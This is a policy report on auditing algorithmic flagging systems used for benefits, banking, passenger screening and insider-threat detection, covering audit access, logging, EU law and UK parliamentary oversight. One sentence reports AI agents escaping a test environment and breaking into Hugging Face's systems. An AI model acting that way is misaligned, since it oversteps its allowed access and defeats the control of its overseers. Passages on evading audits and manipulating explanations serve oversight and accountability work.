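*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, which only lets auditors query a model, from white-box access, which gives them full access to its workings. Grey-box access falls between the two. The paper uses the term "outside-the-box" access for access to documents, source code, data and the results of internal tests.

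Documents are easy to provide and can settle important questions. An auditor with a complete list of indicators would have seen that the Dutch childcare-benefit model used nationality. But some faults can be found only with outcome data. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted the cost of treatment as a stand-in for medical need. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker at the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised their share of the extra places from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor could have read every weight without noticing the disparity, because the model predicted cost well.

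Auditors need decision logs because fairness tests require many cases. If a model flags about 5% of each of two groups, an auditor needs roughly 3,650 cases from each to measure the gap between them to within one percentage point. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports simulations of such audits on small classifiers. More queries reduced the error in the estimated gap by 4 to 10 percentage points when the auditor also had enough computing capacity, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

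*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that queries should be the minimum for any audit, because they work on every type of model and test the system's actual behaviour. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful but consider them inadequate alone. An auditor can't try every possible case, so the result depends on which ones they think of. Queries also can't separate a classifier from whatever surrounds it, such as a hand-written rule that adds every claim from one postcode to the queue. A developer who knows the test cases can correct only those answers and leave the fault in place.

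An institution could also answer a query dishonestly by returning the model's result for a different case. Goyal and colleagues trained programs to detect this. With only the yes-or-no results, the programs did no better than chance, however many queries they had. With access to the raw score and the model's internal layers, they correctly ranked an average of about 69% of pairs containing one honest and one manipulated example, up from 50%. These were artificial classifiers with five inputs, so the exact figures may not apply to real systems. An auditor with a copy of the model can avoid the problem by running the queries independently.

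The institution might also change the model after the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much worse a model could become while still giving the audited answers. For two groups of equal size s, the gap in results can widen by

$$\frac{N-B}{s}$$

where B is the number of audited cases and N is the number of people whose result the institution could change to widen the gap. Suppose a model flags 40 of 1,000 men and 60 of 1,000 women, and the auditor checks 200 cases. The institution could clear the 40 flagged men and flag the 940 unflagged women, so N is 980. Even if the auditor picks the best 200 cases to check, the gap can grow by 78 percentage points.

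That would soon be discovered, because most women would now appear in the decision logs as under review. Verma and colleagues also found that ordinary models could not change as much as the formula allows. But a smaller change could go unnoticed. The auditor should therefore record the model's digital fingerprint and later compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

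Casper and colleagues wrote mainly about large neural networks, for which white-box access means studying millions of internal numbers. Most classifiers that flag people are far simpler to inspect. A logistic model is a short list of weights. A fraud model with 250 decision trees, each up to six levels deep, can have 16,000 end points. That is too many for a person to read, but a program can list every branch that tests a particular indicator.

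### The record of one flag

Most complaints concern a single flag, often months old. For the bank transfer of €9,000 described earlier, an auditor in November would need this record from March:

| Item | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Fingerprint of the March model | Run the same model again |
| Inputs | Every indicator's value that day, with its source | Find wrong or outdated data |
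| Score | 0.83 | Compare with the result of the new run |
| Threshold | 0.75 | Confirm that the score justified a flag |
| Explanation shown | "Four incoming payments in two days", with the software's settings | Learn what the analyst was told |
| Operator's decision | Closed, after the customer sent documents | See whether anyone considered her evidence |
| Outcome | No laundering found by November | Judge the flag and the decision |

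The auditor runs the March inputs through the March model. If the result is 0.83, the record is consistent. If it is 0.71, someone has changed the model, the inputs or the log, or the record is incomplete. The auditor needs copies of the inputs from March because the bank may have since corrected an address or updated the customer's age. The auditor also needs a copy of the original explanation and its comparison group, since a different group could produce a different main reason.

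Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026) add in *Explainability Solution Space* that compliance officers and regulators need tamper-evident logs. One way to provide them is to include in each entry a fingerprint of the previous entry, and to deposit the latest fingerprint outside the institution. If someone alters an old entry, it will no longer match the fingerprint in the next one.

Their example is a European bank that scores about 4.2 million card payments a day on 87 indicators. The reported accuracy implies about 3,900 flags a day. The bank needs to keep the full record for those, and at least the inputs, score and model version for the rest, so that an auditor can also examine the payments the model did not flag. If each indicator takes eight bytes, a day's inputs fill about 3 gigabytes, which is not much for a bank. An agency that buys its classifier may find it harder to get the records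 than to store them. Ragnedda and Ruiu recommend that public contracts guarantee access to documentation, change logs, incident reports and independent testing.

Mestre and colleagues also recommend summarizing the model each week as if-then rules, a method they give the top mark for auditability in their own scoring. However, Aïvodji and colleagues showed that this kind of summary can be manipulated. An auditor can use the summary as a guide to the model, but should test it against the logged decisions.

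### An audit of insider-threat detectors

Some employers use software to flag days on which a worker may have misused their access, for instance by copying confidential files before leaving the company. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) audited such detectors using access to their data, scores and internal workings.

The detectors are language models trained on written records of the workdays of people with no known misuse. A detector reads a new day's record piece by piece and predicts each piece before reading it. The day's score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the detector gave to the piece that came next. A piece given a 50% probability counts as 0.69, and one given a 1% probability counts as 4.6. The days with the highest scores go to an analyst.

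Each record describes the worker, with details such as their job and simulated personality traits, and what the worker did that day. Angdembay recalculated the scores from each part separately. The figures below pair days with an incident with normal days and give the share of pairs in which the incident day scored higher, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Parts counted in the score | Two days of the same worker | Days of any workers |
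|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.684 | 0.663 |
| Profile only | 0.523 | 0.464 |
| Behaviour only | 0.851 | 0.843 |

Part of the original score thus reflected who the worker was, so someone with an unusual profile scored higher even on an ordinary day. Scoring behaviour alone improved the ranking for 58 of the 70 insiders in the data. Comparison within one worker is more useful to an analyst reviewing that person's alerts, but 99.53% of the pairs in the usual test compare two different people.

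The profile can still affect the score even when it is not itself scored, because the detector reads it before predicting the behaviour. When Angdembay put another worker's profile into a record, the same behaviour became more surprising.

#### Reasons found inside the model

Angdembay explained the flags using a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, called features. The explanation consisted of the five features whose activity on insiders' incident days most exceeded their activity in a comparison group. Changing the comparison group, or giving each insider equal weight, replaced much of the list. The original five were active on only 14 of the 73 incident days reserved for testing, and those 14 belonged to two people. A feature that an employer presents as a sign of insider threats may therefore reflect one or two people's habits.

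Angdembay then removed five such features inside the model. The model's predictions got worse, so the detector did use the features. But relative to a control, removing them hurt predictions no more on incident days than on matched normal days. The features helped the detector predict people's work in general, but the test provided no evidence that they were signs of misuse.

#### The tipping radius

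The control in such a test changes the model's internal activity in a way that is as similar as possible to removing the features, but leaves them in place. The difference between the two effects shows how much the features matter, though someone has to decide what counts as similar.

A valuer who wants to know how much a garden adds to the price of a house has the same problem. She compares the house with the most similar one that has no garden. Which house she picks depends on whether she cares mostly about floor area or about distance to the station, and the garden may seem valuable in one comparison but worthless in the other. The tipping radius is the smallest shift in her priorities that would make the garden seem to add nothing, so a small radius means her conclusion is fragile.

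For a model, the priorities are the weights given to different parts of its internal activity, and the radius is approximately

$$r^* = \frac{2|\theta|}{\lVert c\rVert_1}$$

Here θ is the measured difference between the removal and the control, and the denominator adds up how strongly that difference responds to each weight. Angdembay compared the radius with the distance between two standard similarity measures, one that counts every neuron equally and one that counts each relative to its typical size.

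In 33 of 34 runs on seven language models, the tipping radius was at most 18% of that distance. Moving the measure that far in the worst direction removed at least 58% of the difference or reversed it. Random changes of the same size usually had little effect, so an ordinary robustness check would have missed the problem. After seeing the results, someone who wanted a particular verdict could search for a measure that produced it. Angdembay therefore recommends choosing the measure beforehand and publishing the tipping radius with the result.

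Switching from one standard measure to the other changed the size of the main effects but not their direction, so honest tests need not give arbitrary answers. Only 8 of the 34 runs used models trained as insider-threat detectors. The others used general-purpose models that read security logs, simulated working days or web text. In the trained detectors, the effects were often too small to measure reliably, so the evidence of fragility is weaker for the systems an employer would use.

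The scoring results come from simulated logs with scripted incidents, and the data used to compare feature selections contain only five insiders. Some later runs used real security logs, but only to test the choice of similarity measure. No analysts took part, and the study did not test whether scoring behaviour alone would lead to fewer false accusations at a working threshold. Even so, an auditor of a real detector could repeat the simplest checks: score the profile and the behaviour separately, compare each worker with themselves, and see whether the reasons still hold when the comparison group changes.

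### Protecting secrets during an audit

Institutions often object that an auditor with this much access could leak the model, customers' data or the signs of fraud that the institution looks for. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of protection. Auditors can practise on a mock model with mock data, then test the real model through an interface that never releases the weights. They can work in a secure room on the institution's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules can impose penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing.

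An institution can also split access among auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that general auditors read policies and records, while technical evaluators examine the model in a clean room with no outside network connection and no way to export data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) mentions giving different parts of an audit to different auditors, so that fewer people see everything.

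Newer designs rely less on trust. *Attestable Audits* (2025) puts the model and the auditor's tests into a protected area of a processor, so the institution can't see the tests and prepare for them, and the auditor can't copy the model. The computer then publishes the results with a fingerprint of the model, so users can later verify that the institution hasn't replaced the version that passed.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to let a customer check an explanation without seeing the model. The bank first commits to a fixed model, and later supplies a mathematical proof that it computed the explanation from that model by the agreed method. In tests on small models, checking a proof took 0.12 seconds and producing one took up to 1.5 minutes, which is too slow for every card payment but fast enough for disputed flags. However, the proof guarantees only that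 the bank followed the method. If the committed model contains a disguise like the one Slack and colleagues built, the customer gets a misleading explanation even though the proof is valid.

These proposals show that controlled access is feasible, but none measures how often auditors leak. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them. A clean room can stop an auditor from copying a billion weights, but it can't stop them from remembering that four payments in two days set off a flag. Protecting a short list of indicators therefore depends mainly on a small audit team and penalties for leaks.

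Restrictions can also make an audit nearly useless. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but they could address only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

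A benefit agency has a weaker case for limiting auditors' access if thousands of its caseworkers already see the indicators. A few auditors with a legal duty of secrecy add little to the risk of a leak. The agency can reasonably insist that they work on its premises and take no copies, but they still need to choose their own tests and run them on the model in use.

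## What oversight bodies and courts need

An auditor who finds that a benefit agency flags honest students too often can report it, but usually can't make the agency stop. An oversight body has that power, so it has to decide whether the system should run at all, for what purpose and within what limits.

### Purpose, law and counts

Oversight bodies and courts first need to know a system's purpose, because it determines what counts as a mistake. A classifier trained only on overpayments won't flag a family that receives too little, though the agency may say that it finds incorrect benefit claims. The *Report on Accounts* (2026) from Britain's National Audit Office puts overpayments by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) at about £9.9 billion in 2025–26. The department also underpaid £1.2 billion through its own mistakes, and claimants missed another £3.7 billion because of theirs.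 A committee could reasonably approve a system that looks for both kinds of error but reject one that only looks for money to reclaim.

The legal basis for a system limits the data it can use as well as its purpose. A law that lets an agency compare declared incomes with tax records doesn't necessarily let it add phone records, however well they predict errors. Members therefore need the list of indicators and the source of each one. They rarely need the weights, but they should know which indicators could stand in for a forbidden one, as a postcode can for ethnic origin.

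Oversight bodies and courts also need counts, and an agency's ordinary records don't include all of them. Suppose reviewers at the invented agency check its 5,850 flags, of which 900 are right.

| Reviewer's decision | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag confirmed | 850 | 250 | 1,100 |
| Flag dismissed | 50 | 4,700 | 4,750 |
| All flags | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |

The agency's files contain only the last column, so it would report that reviewers overruled 81% of flags and that the hit rate was 18.8%. The true hit rate is 15.4%, and 250 households with correct claims have been treated as overpaid. To discover this, the agency needs staff who don't know the first result to recheck a random sample of closed files.

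Without such a recheck, nobody can interpret the rate at which reviewers overrule the system. A high rate can result from careful review or a poor classifier, and a low rate from accurate flags or reviewers who confirm whatever the screen shows. In this example, the recheck would show that reviewers did fairly well, dismissing 95% of the false flags and 6% of the correct ones.

Effects by group need the same care. Suppose 1% of claims are wrong in each of two groups, claimants born in the country and claimants born abroad, and the classifier flags 90% of the wrong claims in each.

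| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrong claims | 800 | 200 |
| Correct claims flagged | 3,000 | 1,950 |
| Share of correct claims flagged | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| Hit rate | 19.4% | 8.5% |

The totals are the same as before, so a committee that saw only the totals would not notice that an honest claimant born abroad is 2.6 times as likely to face a review as one born in the country.

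Finally, the members need to hear about changes, because they approved a particular version for a particular use. The figures behind the approval could become worthless if the agency lowers the threshold, retrains the model, adds a data source or starts using the scores to decide whose payments to suspend. A committee can write limits into the permission. For example, it might allow 6,000 flags a year, require the agency to return to the committee if it flags correct claims in one group more than 1.5 times as often as in another, and let the permission expire after two years. The invented agency would already have to return under the limit on group differences. An institution can also appoint a standing body to consider such questions, as France's family-benefits agency did with its ethics committee.

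### The ruling on airline passengers

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), in case C-817/19, is unusually specific about who should learn what. An EU directive requires airlines to send their booking records, known as passenger name records or PNR, to a special unit in each member state, which screens them for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive, and Belgium's constitutional court asked the EU court whether the directive was valid.

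In the first step of the screening, a program compares each booking with databases of wanted people and objects, or with "pre-determined criteria", which this report calls indicators and the rules for combining them. If the program flags a passenger, an agent in the unit must review the case personally. The unit may pass the passenger's data to the police or other authorities only after that review. The court accepted that the first step has a "fairly substantial margin of error", because it relies on unverified data.

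The court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. Units can't base criteria on ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or several other characteristics, and they can't use neutrally worded criteria that put people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage. The criteria must cover circumstances that count in a passenger's favour as well as against them. Units must also review the criteria regularly and use their experience to reduce false flags as much as possible.

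Paragraphs 205 to 212 then give each reader something different:

| Reader | Entitlement or duty |
|---|---|
| Reviewing agents | Objective criteria for checking whether a flag is right and free of discrimination; their unit must keep records of the processing and the review |
| Authorities that receive the case | They may not act on the automated result alone, and must prefer the agent's conclusion where the two differ |
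| Passenger, before any court case | Enough understanding of how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to go to court, but not necessarily the criteria themselves |
| Court | All the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs apply them |
| Passenger, in court | The same as the court, except where State security is under threat |
| Data protection officer | All data the unit processes, including the criteria and databases |
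| National supervisory authority | Its investigations and audits may cover the criteria and databases |

Suppose a man buys a one-way ticket in cash the day before an unusual journey, and this combination matches a criterion. The agent who reviews the match is instructed to look for an ordinary explanation. If she finds a return flight with another airline and nothing else suspicious, she closes the case, and the police never receive his data. If she finds no explanation and has reasonable grounds for suspicion, she passes the case on, and border police may question him. The police could tell him that the program compares booking and payment details with fixed patterns, that a person checked the result, and that religion and ethnic origin play no part. They needn't reveal that cash and a late booking set off the flag. If he sues, the judge will see the criterion, and normally he will too.

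This sequence gives the agent and the judge what they need, but it may not give the passenger what he needs before the lawsuit. He has to decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether to sue, yet the authorities may withhold the fact that would show him whether he has a case. A general description is enough for someone who suspects that the whole system is unlawful, but it is much less useful to someone whose booking contained a clerical error. He may have to sue to find out that he has grounds to, and most people won't do that over twenty minutes with a border guard.

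The court therefore relies heavily on the officials who can see the criteria without waiting for a lawsuit. In paragraph 180 it adds that the data protection officer, the supervisory authority and the unit itself must have enough staff and equipment for their reviews, since an office without staff to send can make little use of a right of inspection.

Paragraphs 194 to 212 of the court's judgment set no limit on the share of flags that are false and don't require any authority to publish that share. From the records that units must keep, someone could count how many passengers the program flagged, how many the agents cleared and how many proved to be involved in a crime. A parliament that wants to know whether the screening is worthwhile has to ask for those counts. The civil liberties group Statewatch said the court had restricted the use of passenger data but had also legitimised it as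 a policing tool. The Hague's district court went further in 2020 and stopped SyRI, a Dutch system for finding welfare fraud, partly because outsiders could not verify how it worked.

### How far the bar on self-learning systems reaches

Paragraph 194 is the most disputed part of the ruling. Because the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, the court held that units may not use machine learning in self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review" the assessment process, in particular the criteria and their weighting.

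On a narrow reading, this bars only systems that change themselves while in use. A unit could train a model on past cases, have staff examine the result, freeze it and apply it. The criteria would be fixed before the program processed any passenger's booking. The unit could even retrain the model every month, provided that someone reviewed each new version. It is less clear what would count as a review, since a manager could check only that accuracy had gone up, without looking at the criteria or their weights.

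A broad reading starts from the court's reasons in paragraph 195. The court observed that AI technology is opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program flagged someone. An agent then could not review the flag properly, and the passenger might lose the right to an effective remedy, especially when challenging discrimination. Freezing a model does not solve this problem, because a large neural network is just as hard to understand after training as during it. The directive also requires the units to set the criteria, and it is doubtful that staff have "set" thousands of branches that a training program produced.

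| System | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written by staff | Allowed | Allowed |
| Logistic model with a few indicators, approved and frozen | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Large model, approved and frozen, whose flags nobody can explain | Allowed | Barred |
| Model that adjusts its own weights every night without review | Barred | Barred |

The narrow reading fits the wording of paragraph 194 better, since the court could easily have barred all machine learning and didn't. But the readings differ less in practice than they appear to in the table. Even if the bar doesn't cover the frozen large model, the unit still has to give its agents objective criteria for checking a flag, help the passenger understand how the system works and show the judge how the program applied its criteria. A unit that can't explain its flags would have trouble with all three. It's still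 unsettled how good an explanation has to be, and the attribution methods described earlier can give different reasons for the same flag.

The bar comes from a single word in a directive about air passengers, so it doesn't directly bind a bank or a benefit agency. Their explanations fall mainly under general data protection law, as do the court's later cases on credit scores. But the argument about effective remedies could apply more widely, because it rests on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

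### How the EU AI Act divides information

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers many more kinds of system. Its strictest rules are for uses it classes as high-risk, including decisions about public benefits, credit scoring and several kinds of police and border work. Software for detecting financial fraud is exempt from the credit category, so many of the flags in a bank's queue fall outside these rules. The benefits category covers systems that assess eligibility for essential benefits, or that are used to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A benefit agency could argue that choosing claims for review is none of these, but that would be hard to defend if the reviews regularly end in repayment demands.

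The Act calls the developer of a system its provider and the institution that uses it the deployer. It divides the information about a high-risk system roughly as follows:

| Reader | What the Act provides | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups; automatic logs, to be kept for at least six months | 12, 13, 26 |
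| Operator | Training, authority to overrule the system, and a design that helps her understand its limits and guard against automation bias | 14, 26 |
| Flagged person | Notice that the system is in use; after certain adverse decisions, an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 26, 86 |
| Market surveillance authority | Documentation and development datasets; source code if it is necessary and other checks have proved insufficient | 74 |
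| Bodies that protect fundamental rights | Documentation, through the market surveillance authority | 77 |
| Public | An entry in an EU database, except that entries for police, migration and border systems go into a section only authorities can see | 49 |

Under Article 78, the authorities must keep trade secrets and other sensitive information confidential. If a police or immigration authority has developed its own system, the technical documentation stays on its premises, and only inspectors with security clearance may read it. This resembles the controlled access that Casper and colleagues proposed for auditors. The public learns very little, since even the existence of a border system may appear only in the closed section of the database.

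Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation only after an adverse decision with legal or similarly significant effects. In the invented agency, reviewers dismissed 4,750 of the 5,850 flags. Most of the people in those dismissed cases would have no right to learn why the agency had flagged them, although some might if, for example, a long review had delayed their rent money. Those who receive no explanation depend on an authority that looks at the totals to protect them.

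In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed parts of this scheme. According to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 77 now directs bodies such as equality commissions to the market surveillance authority, which must give them what they need for their work and, where necessary, obtain it from the provider or deployer without undue delay. This spares a small commission from arguing with a large supplier, but makes the commission dependent on how quickly the authority acts.

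A second change makes it easier to produce figures by group. An agency can't tell whether it flags disabled people or an ethnic minority too often if it doesn't know who belongs to these groups, and data protection law restricts the use of data on membership. The old text made an exception for providers of high-risk systems that needed to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends the exception to deployers, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. The European Union cites risk-scoring tools for public permits as an example of why this was needed.

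Article 4a lets the agency use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, isn't enough. The agency may not share the data with other parties and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. An outside overseer who relies on this exception may therefore see only the agency's results, unless another law gives access to the data. Article 4a permits deployers to check for bias this way but doesn't require it, so an agency that would rather not know how it treats a minority can choose not to check.

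### Which provisions apply now

The same regulation postponed much of the Act. The EU's explanation was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amended *Article 113* sets the dates:

- Article 78, on confidentiality, has applied since 2 August 2025.
- Articles 49, 74, 77 and 86 fall under the general date of 2 August 2026.
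- Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses discussed here.

The middle group is less useful than its date suggests, because registration, access to development data and the right to an explanation all apply only to high-risk systems. The rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to these uses until December 2027 either. If a claimant cited Article 86 in December 2026, the right would formally be in force, but the agency could answer that no system yet counts as high-risk. A court might disagree, but for now she would do better to rely on data protection law.

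Older systems get even more time. According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the Act applies to a high-risk system already in use before the rules start only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Regardless of any changes, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefit agency that introduces a classifier in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design may therefore have almost three extra years, and a private lender's old credit model could stay outside the rules indefinitely. Much will depend on whether routine retraining counts as a significant design change, and on having a reliable record of what changed and when.

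### What Britain's Parliament could learn

None of this binds the DWP, since Britain has left the EU. Members of Parliament learn about the department's classifiers from ministers' answers, officials' evidence and the work of the National Audit Office, which has a legal right to see government documents.

Since May 2022 the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to flag possible fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment of the main working-age benefit. The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reports a hearing where the department's top official, Peter Schofield, argued that publishing too much could help fraudsters. His colleague Neil Couling promised that analysts who did not run the system would oversee checks on it, and that the publishable results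 would appear in the next annual accounts so that Parliament could "see for itself".

The first detailed results came out in July 2025. As the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* describes them, the model referred too many people aged 45 and over and too many non-UK nationals for review, and these groups were more likely to have to find extra evidence for their claims. That is the kind of finding an oversight body needs, and the department deserves some credit for publishing it. But it arrived three years after the model went into use. The department also released operational details after years of campaigning, with heavy redactions on how it collects, processes and shares data, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

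The department's main argument for the model is that it identifies risky requests about three times as well as random selection. That ratio alone doesn't show what share of the model's flags are correct. If 2% of randomly chosen requests were fraudulent, about 6% of flagged requests would be. If 20% were fraudulent, about 60% of flagged requests would be. A committee might well accept a model whose flags are correct 60% of the time but refuse one whose flags are correct 6% of the time.

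The model's savings are also modest. The National Audit Office reports an estimated £4.4 million. Its *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) gives an estimate of £4.5 billion for all the department's counter-fraud work over the three years to March 2025, about a thousand times as much.

It is also hard to tell whether fraud in advances has fallen. Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary papers, describes a letter to the Public Accounts Committee in which Schofield estimated this fraud at £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and zero to £60 million in 2024–25. The ranges overlap so much that the true figure could have dropped to zero or tripled from £20 million to £60 million. The department has no formal programme of random checks on advances that could show whether this fraud has fallen.

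#### The question of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic, such as age, sex or race. These are almost exactly the counts an overseer needs. The reply of 22 October, in the UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), contains none of them. Lilian Greenwood, answering for the department, wrote that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation".

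The word "directly" means the answer can be literally true even though a model chose the people whose claims staff examined. The advances model flags a request, a member of staff reviews it, and if she suspects fraud, she makes the referral herself. An earlier reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, was more helpful. The department said it did not use the term "algorithmic fraud detection tool", but it identified the advances model as its only machine-learning model in live use at scale and pointed to the fairness assessment.

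Four weeks after Greenwood's answer, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to help choose Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, which check claims at risk of being incorrect. The department said that staff would make all the decisions, while researchers warned that some claimants could be at a disadvantage. Greenwood had listed the reviews among the department's measures against fraud and error, without mentioning a model.

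MPs had known for some time that such a model was planned. Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy* describes a hearing in which the department said the system would use details from historical cases and admitted that it was biased at that early stage. Training on historical cases introduces the selective labels problem. If staff used to check the self-employed more than others, the model may learn to do the same.

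Greenwood's answer did include one statistic, a benefit fraud rate of 2.2%. The National Audit Office puts the rate at 4.2% of spending when it excludes the State Pension, which has very little fraud. For Universal Credit alone, the rate is 6.8%. All three figures are correct, but none measures how well a model works, and only the last covers the benefit for which the department is testing the new model.

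#### What the auditors' figures cover

The National Audit Office audits the department's accounts to check whether money went where Parliament intended. For the 38th year in a row, the office qualified its opinion because of fraud and error, though this year's estimate for Universal Credit overpayments fell from 9.7% to 8.5% of spending. The day before Greenwood's answer, it also published *DWP's approach to innovation*, which uses six case examples to examine how the department tries out new ideas. The report found valuable experiments and room for more consistent good practice. Neither kind of study is designed to count how many people with correct claims a classifier sends for review.

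The overpayment rate can't fill that gap, because it measures money rather than claims. A rate of 8.5% could come from a few claims that are entirely wrong or many that are slightly wrong, and a model's hit rate would be very different in the two cases. The definition of an error is also disputed. When claimants misreport income from other benefits, the department sometimes records a claimant error even though its own records contain the right figure. The National Audit Office has objected since 2018–19 that these are the department's mistakes. A model's apparent success could therefore depend partly on whether these cases count as claimant errors.

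But the audit suggests an inexpensive test. The department estimates error by checking samples of claims from five or six benefits each year, and Universal Credit was among them in 2025–26. The department could use those claims as a random sample to test the new model, with separate figures for older people or foreign nationals where the sample is large enough. The model must not have been trained on the same claims, or the results would overstate its accuracy. The department could then give Parliament an estimate of the model's errors before using it to select claimants.

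Schofield's worry about helping fraudsters is a weak reason to withhold such totals. A fraudster who learns that a model flagged 50,000 claims and was right about a third of them doesn't know which indicator to avoid. Rates by age or nationality reveal slightly more, since a gang with stolen identities could choose the ones that attract the fewest checks. The department has already accepted that risk for the advances model by publishing which groups the model referred too often.

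MPs can also make evasive answers harder by asking about the selection of claims instead of the referral. They could ask how many claims any model, score or automated rule had selected for any kind of check, how many of those checks found an error, and how many claimants had their payments stopped or reduced while they waited.

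## When the law allows reasons to be withheld

An institution can keep a flag's reasons secret because disclosing them might help fraudsters, the concern Schofield raised with MPs. It may also want to protect a trade secret, other people's data or an investigation. Institutions tend to cite these grounds together, but each concerns a different harm, so each justifies withholding reasons from different people and for a different length of time.

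### Four grounds for secrecy

| Ground | Harm from disclosure | Who may have to go without the information | When the ground lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | People avoid the flag without changing the fact it is meant to detect | The public and, in part, the flagged person | When the institution stops using the indicator |
| Trade secrets | Competitors copy the model | Competitors, and anyone who could pass the details on to them | When the details become generally known or lose their commercial value |
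| Other people's data | The explanation exposes a neighbour, a relative or an informant | The flagged person and the public | When nobody can identify the other person from it |
| Integrity of an investigation | A suspect hides money or destroys evidence | The suspect and anyone who might warn them | When the investigation ends or the suspect learns of it |

None of these is a good reason to keep information from a court or a supervisory authority, whose members have a duty of secrecy and no interest in evading the checks. Even under the passenger-data ruling, the judge gets all the screening criteria, though State security can justify withholding them from a passenger who sues.

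Preventing gaming and protecting an investigation are separate reasons for withholding information, though they are easy to confuse. A customer who learns that her bank is investigating her can move her money, even if she knows nothing about the indicators. Publishing the indicators can help fraudsters adapt to them, including those who are not under investigation. An agency may therefore have to keep a person's case secret while publishing its indicators, or withhold the indicators while telling the person about the case.

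An organization can claim a trade secret only if it has competitors. A benefit agency has none, so it can hardly claim one in a model its own staff built, though a company that sells the same model to several agencies can.

Of the legal grounds for withholding reasons, protecting other people's data is usually the easiest to work around. Suppose the invented benefit agency tells a claimant that her address appears on another claim. If she lives in a hostel with sixty residents, this doesn't reveal who made the other claim, but if she shares a house with one lodger, it tells her that he claims benefits. The agency can instead ask her who lives at the address without mentioning the other claim, which still lets her correct a mistake.

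### Reports of suspected money laundering

Some laws can be stricter than the harm requires. Article 39 of the EU's 2015 anti-money-laundering directive forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has reported, or is about to report, a suspicion about her. The bank also cannot tell her that it is analysing, or may analyse, her account for money laundering. British law has a similar offence, called tipping off, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

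In the earlier example of the €9,000 transfer, the analyst may ask the customer who sent the four payments and why, because banks routinely ask such questions. She is not allowed to say that software flagged the transfer as possible money laundering. The customer can then produce her siblings' messages without knowing what suspicion they disprove. This works well enough if the analyst asks the right question. If the analyst files a report without asking anything, the customer won't know the report exists and can't correct it.

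The ban still allows the bank to inform its supervisor or the police. But it has no end date, so it can outlast the investigation it protects. An innocent customer may never learn why her bank closed her account, even years after the authorities lost interest in her. A permanent ban does shield the employees who file reports and keep criminals from learning what prompts one. Those reasons for hiding the report from her don't apply to a bank's yearly totals of alerts, reports and closed accounts, which don't identify anyone.

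### SyRI and the fear that people would adapt

The Dutch government relied on the risk of gaming in the case of SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, a system that linked public bodies' records to find possible fraud with benefits, allowances and taxes. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how it worked:

1. Two or more bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, asked the minister to run a project.
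2. They supplied data from up to 17 categories, including work, taxes, property and housing. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify.
3. A processor replaced the names with pseudonyms, linked the files and compared them with a risk model. Each indicator earned points, and an improbable one earned more.
4. Analysts at the labour inspectorate examined the cases that reached a fixed threshold and removed false hits.
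5. The minister sent "risk reports" on the remaining people to the participating bodies, which could use them for up to 20 months.

A risk report meant that someone was worth investigating. The law did not require anyone to tell that person about the report. They could find out only if they asked to see the register or if an investigation followed.

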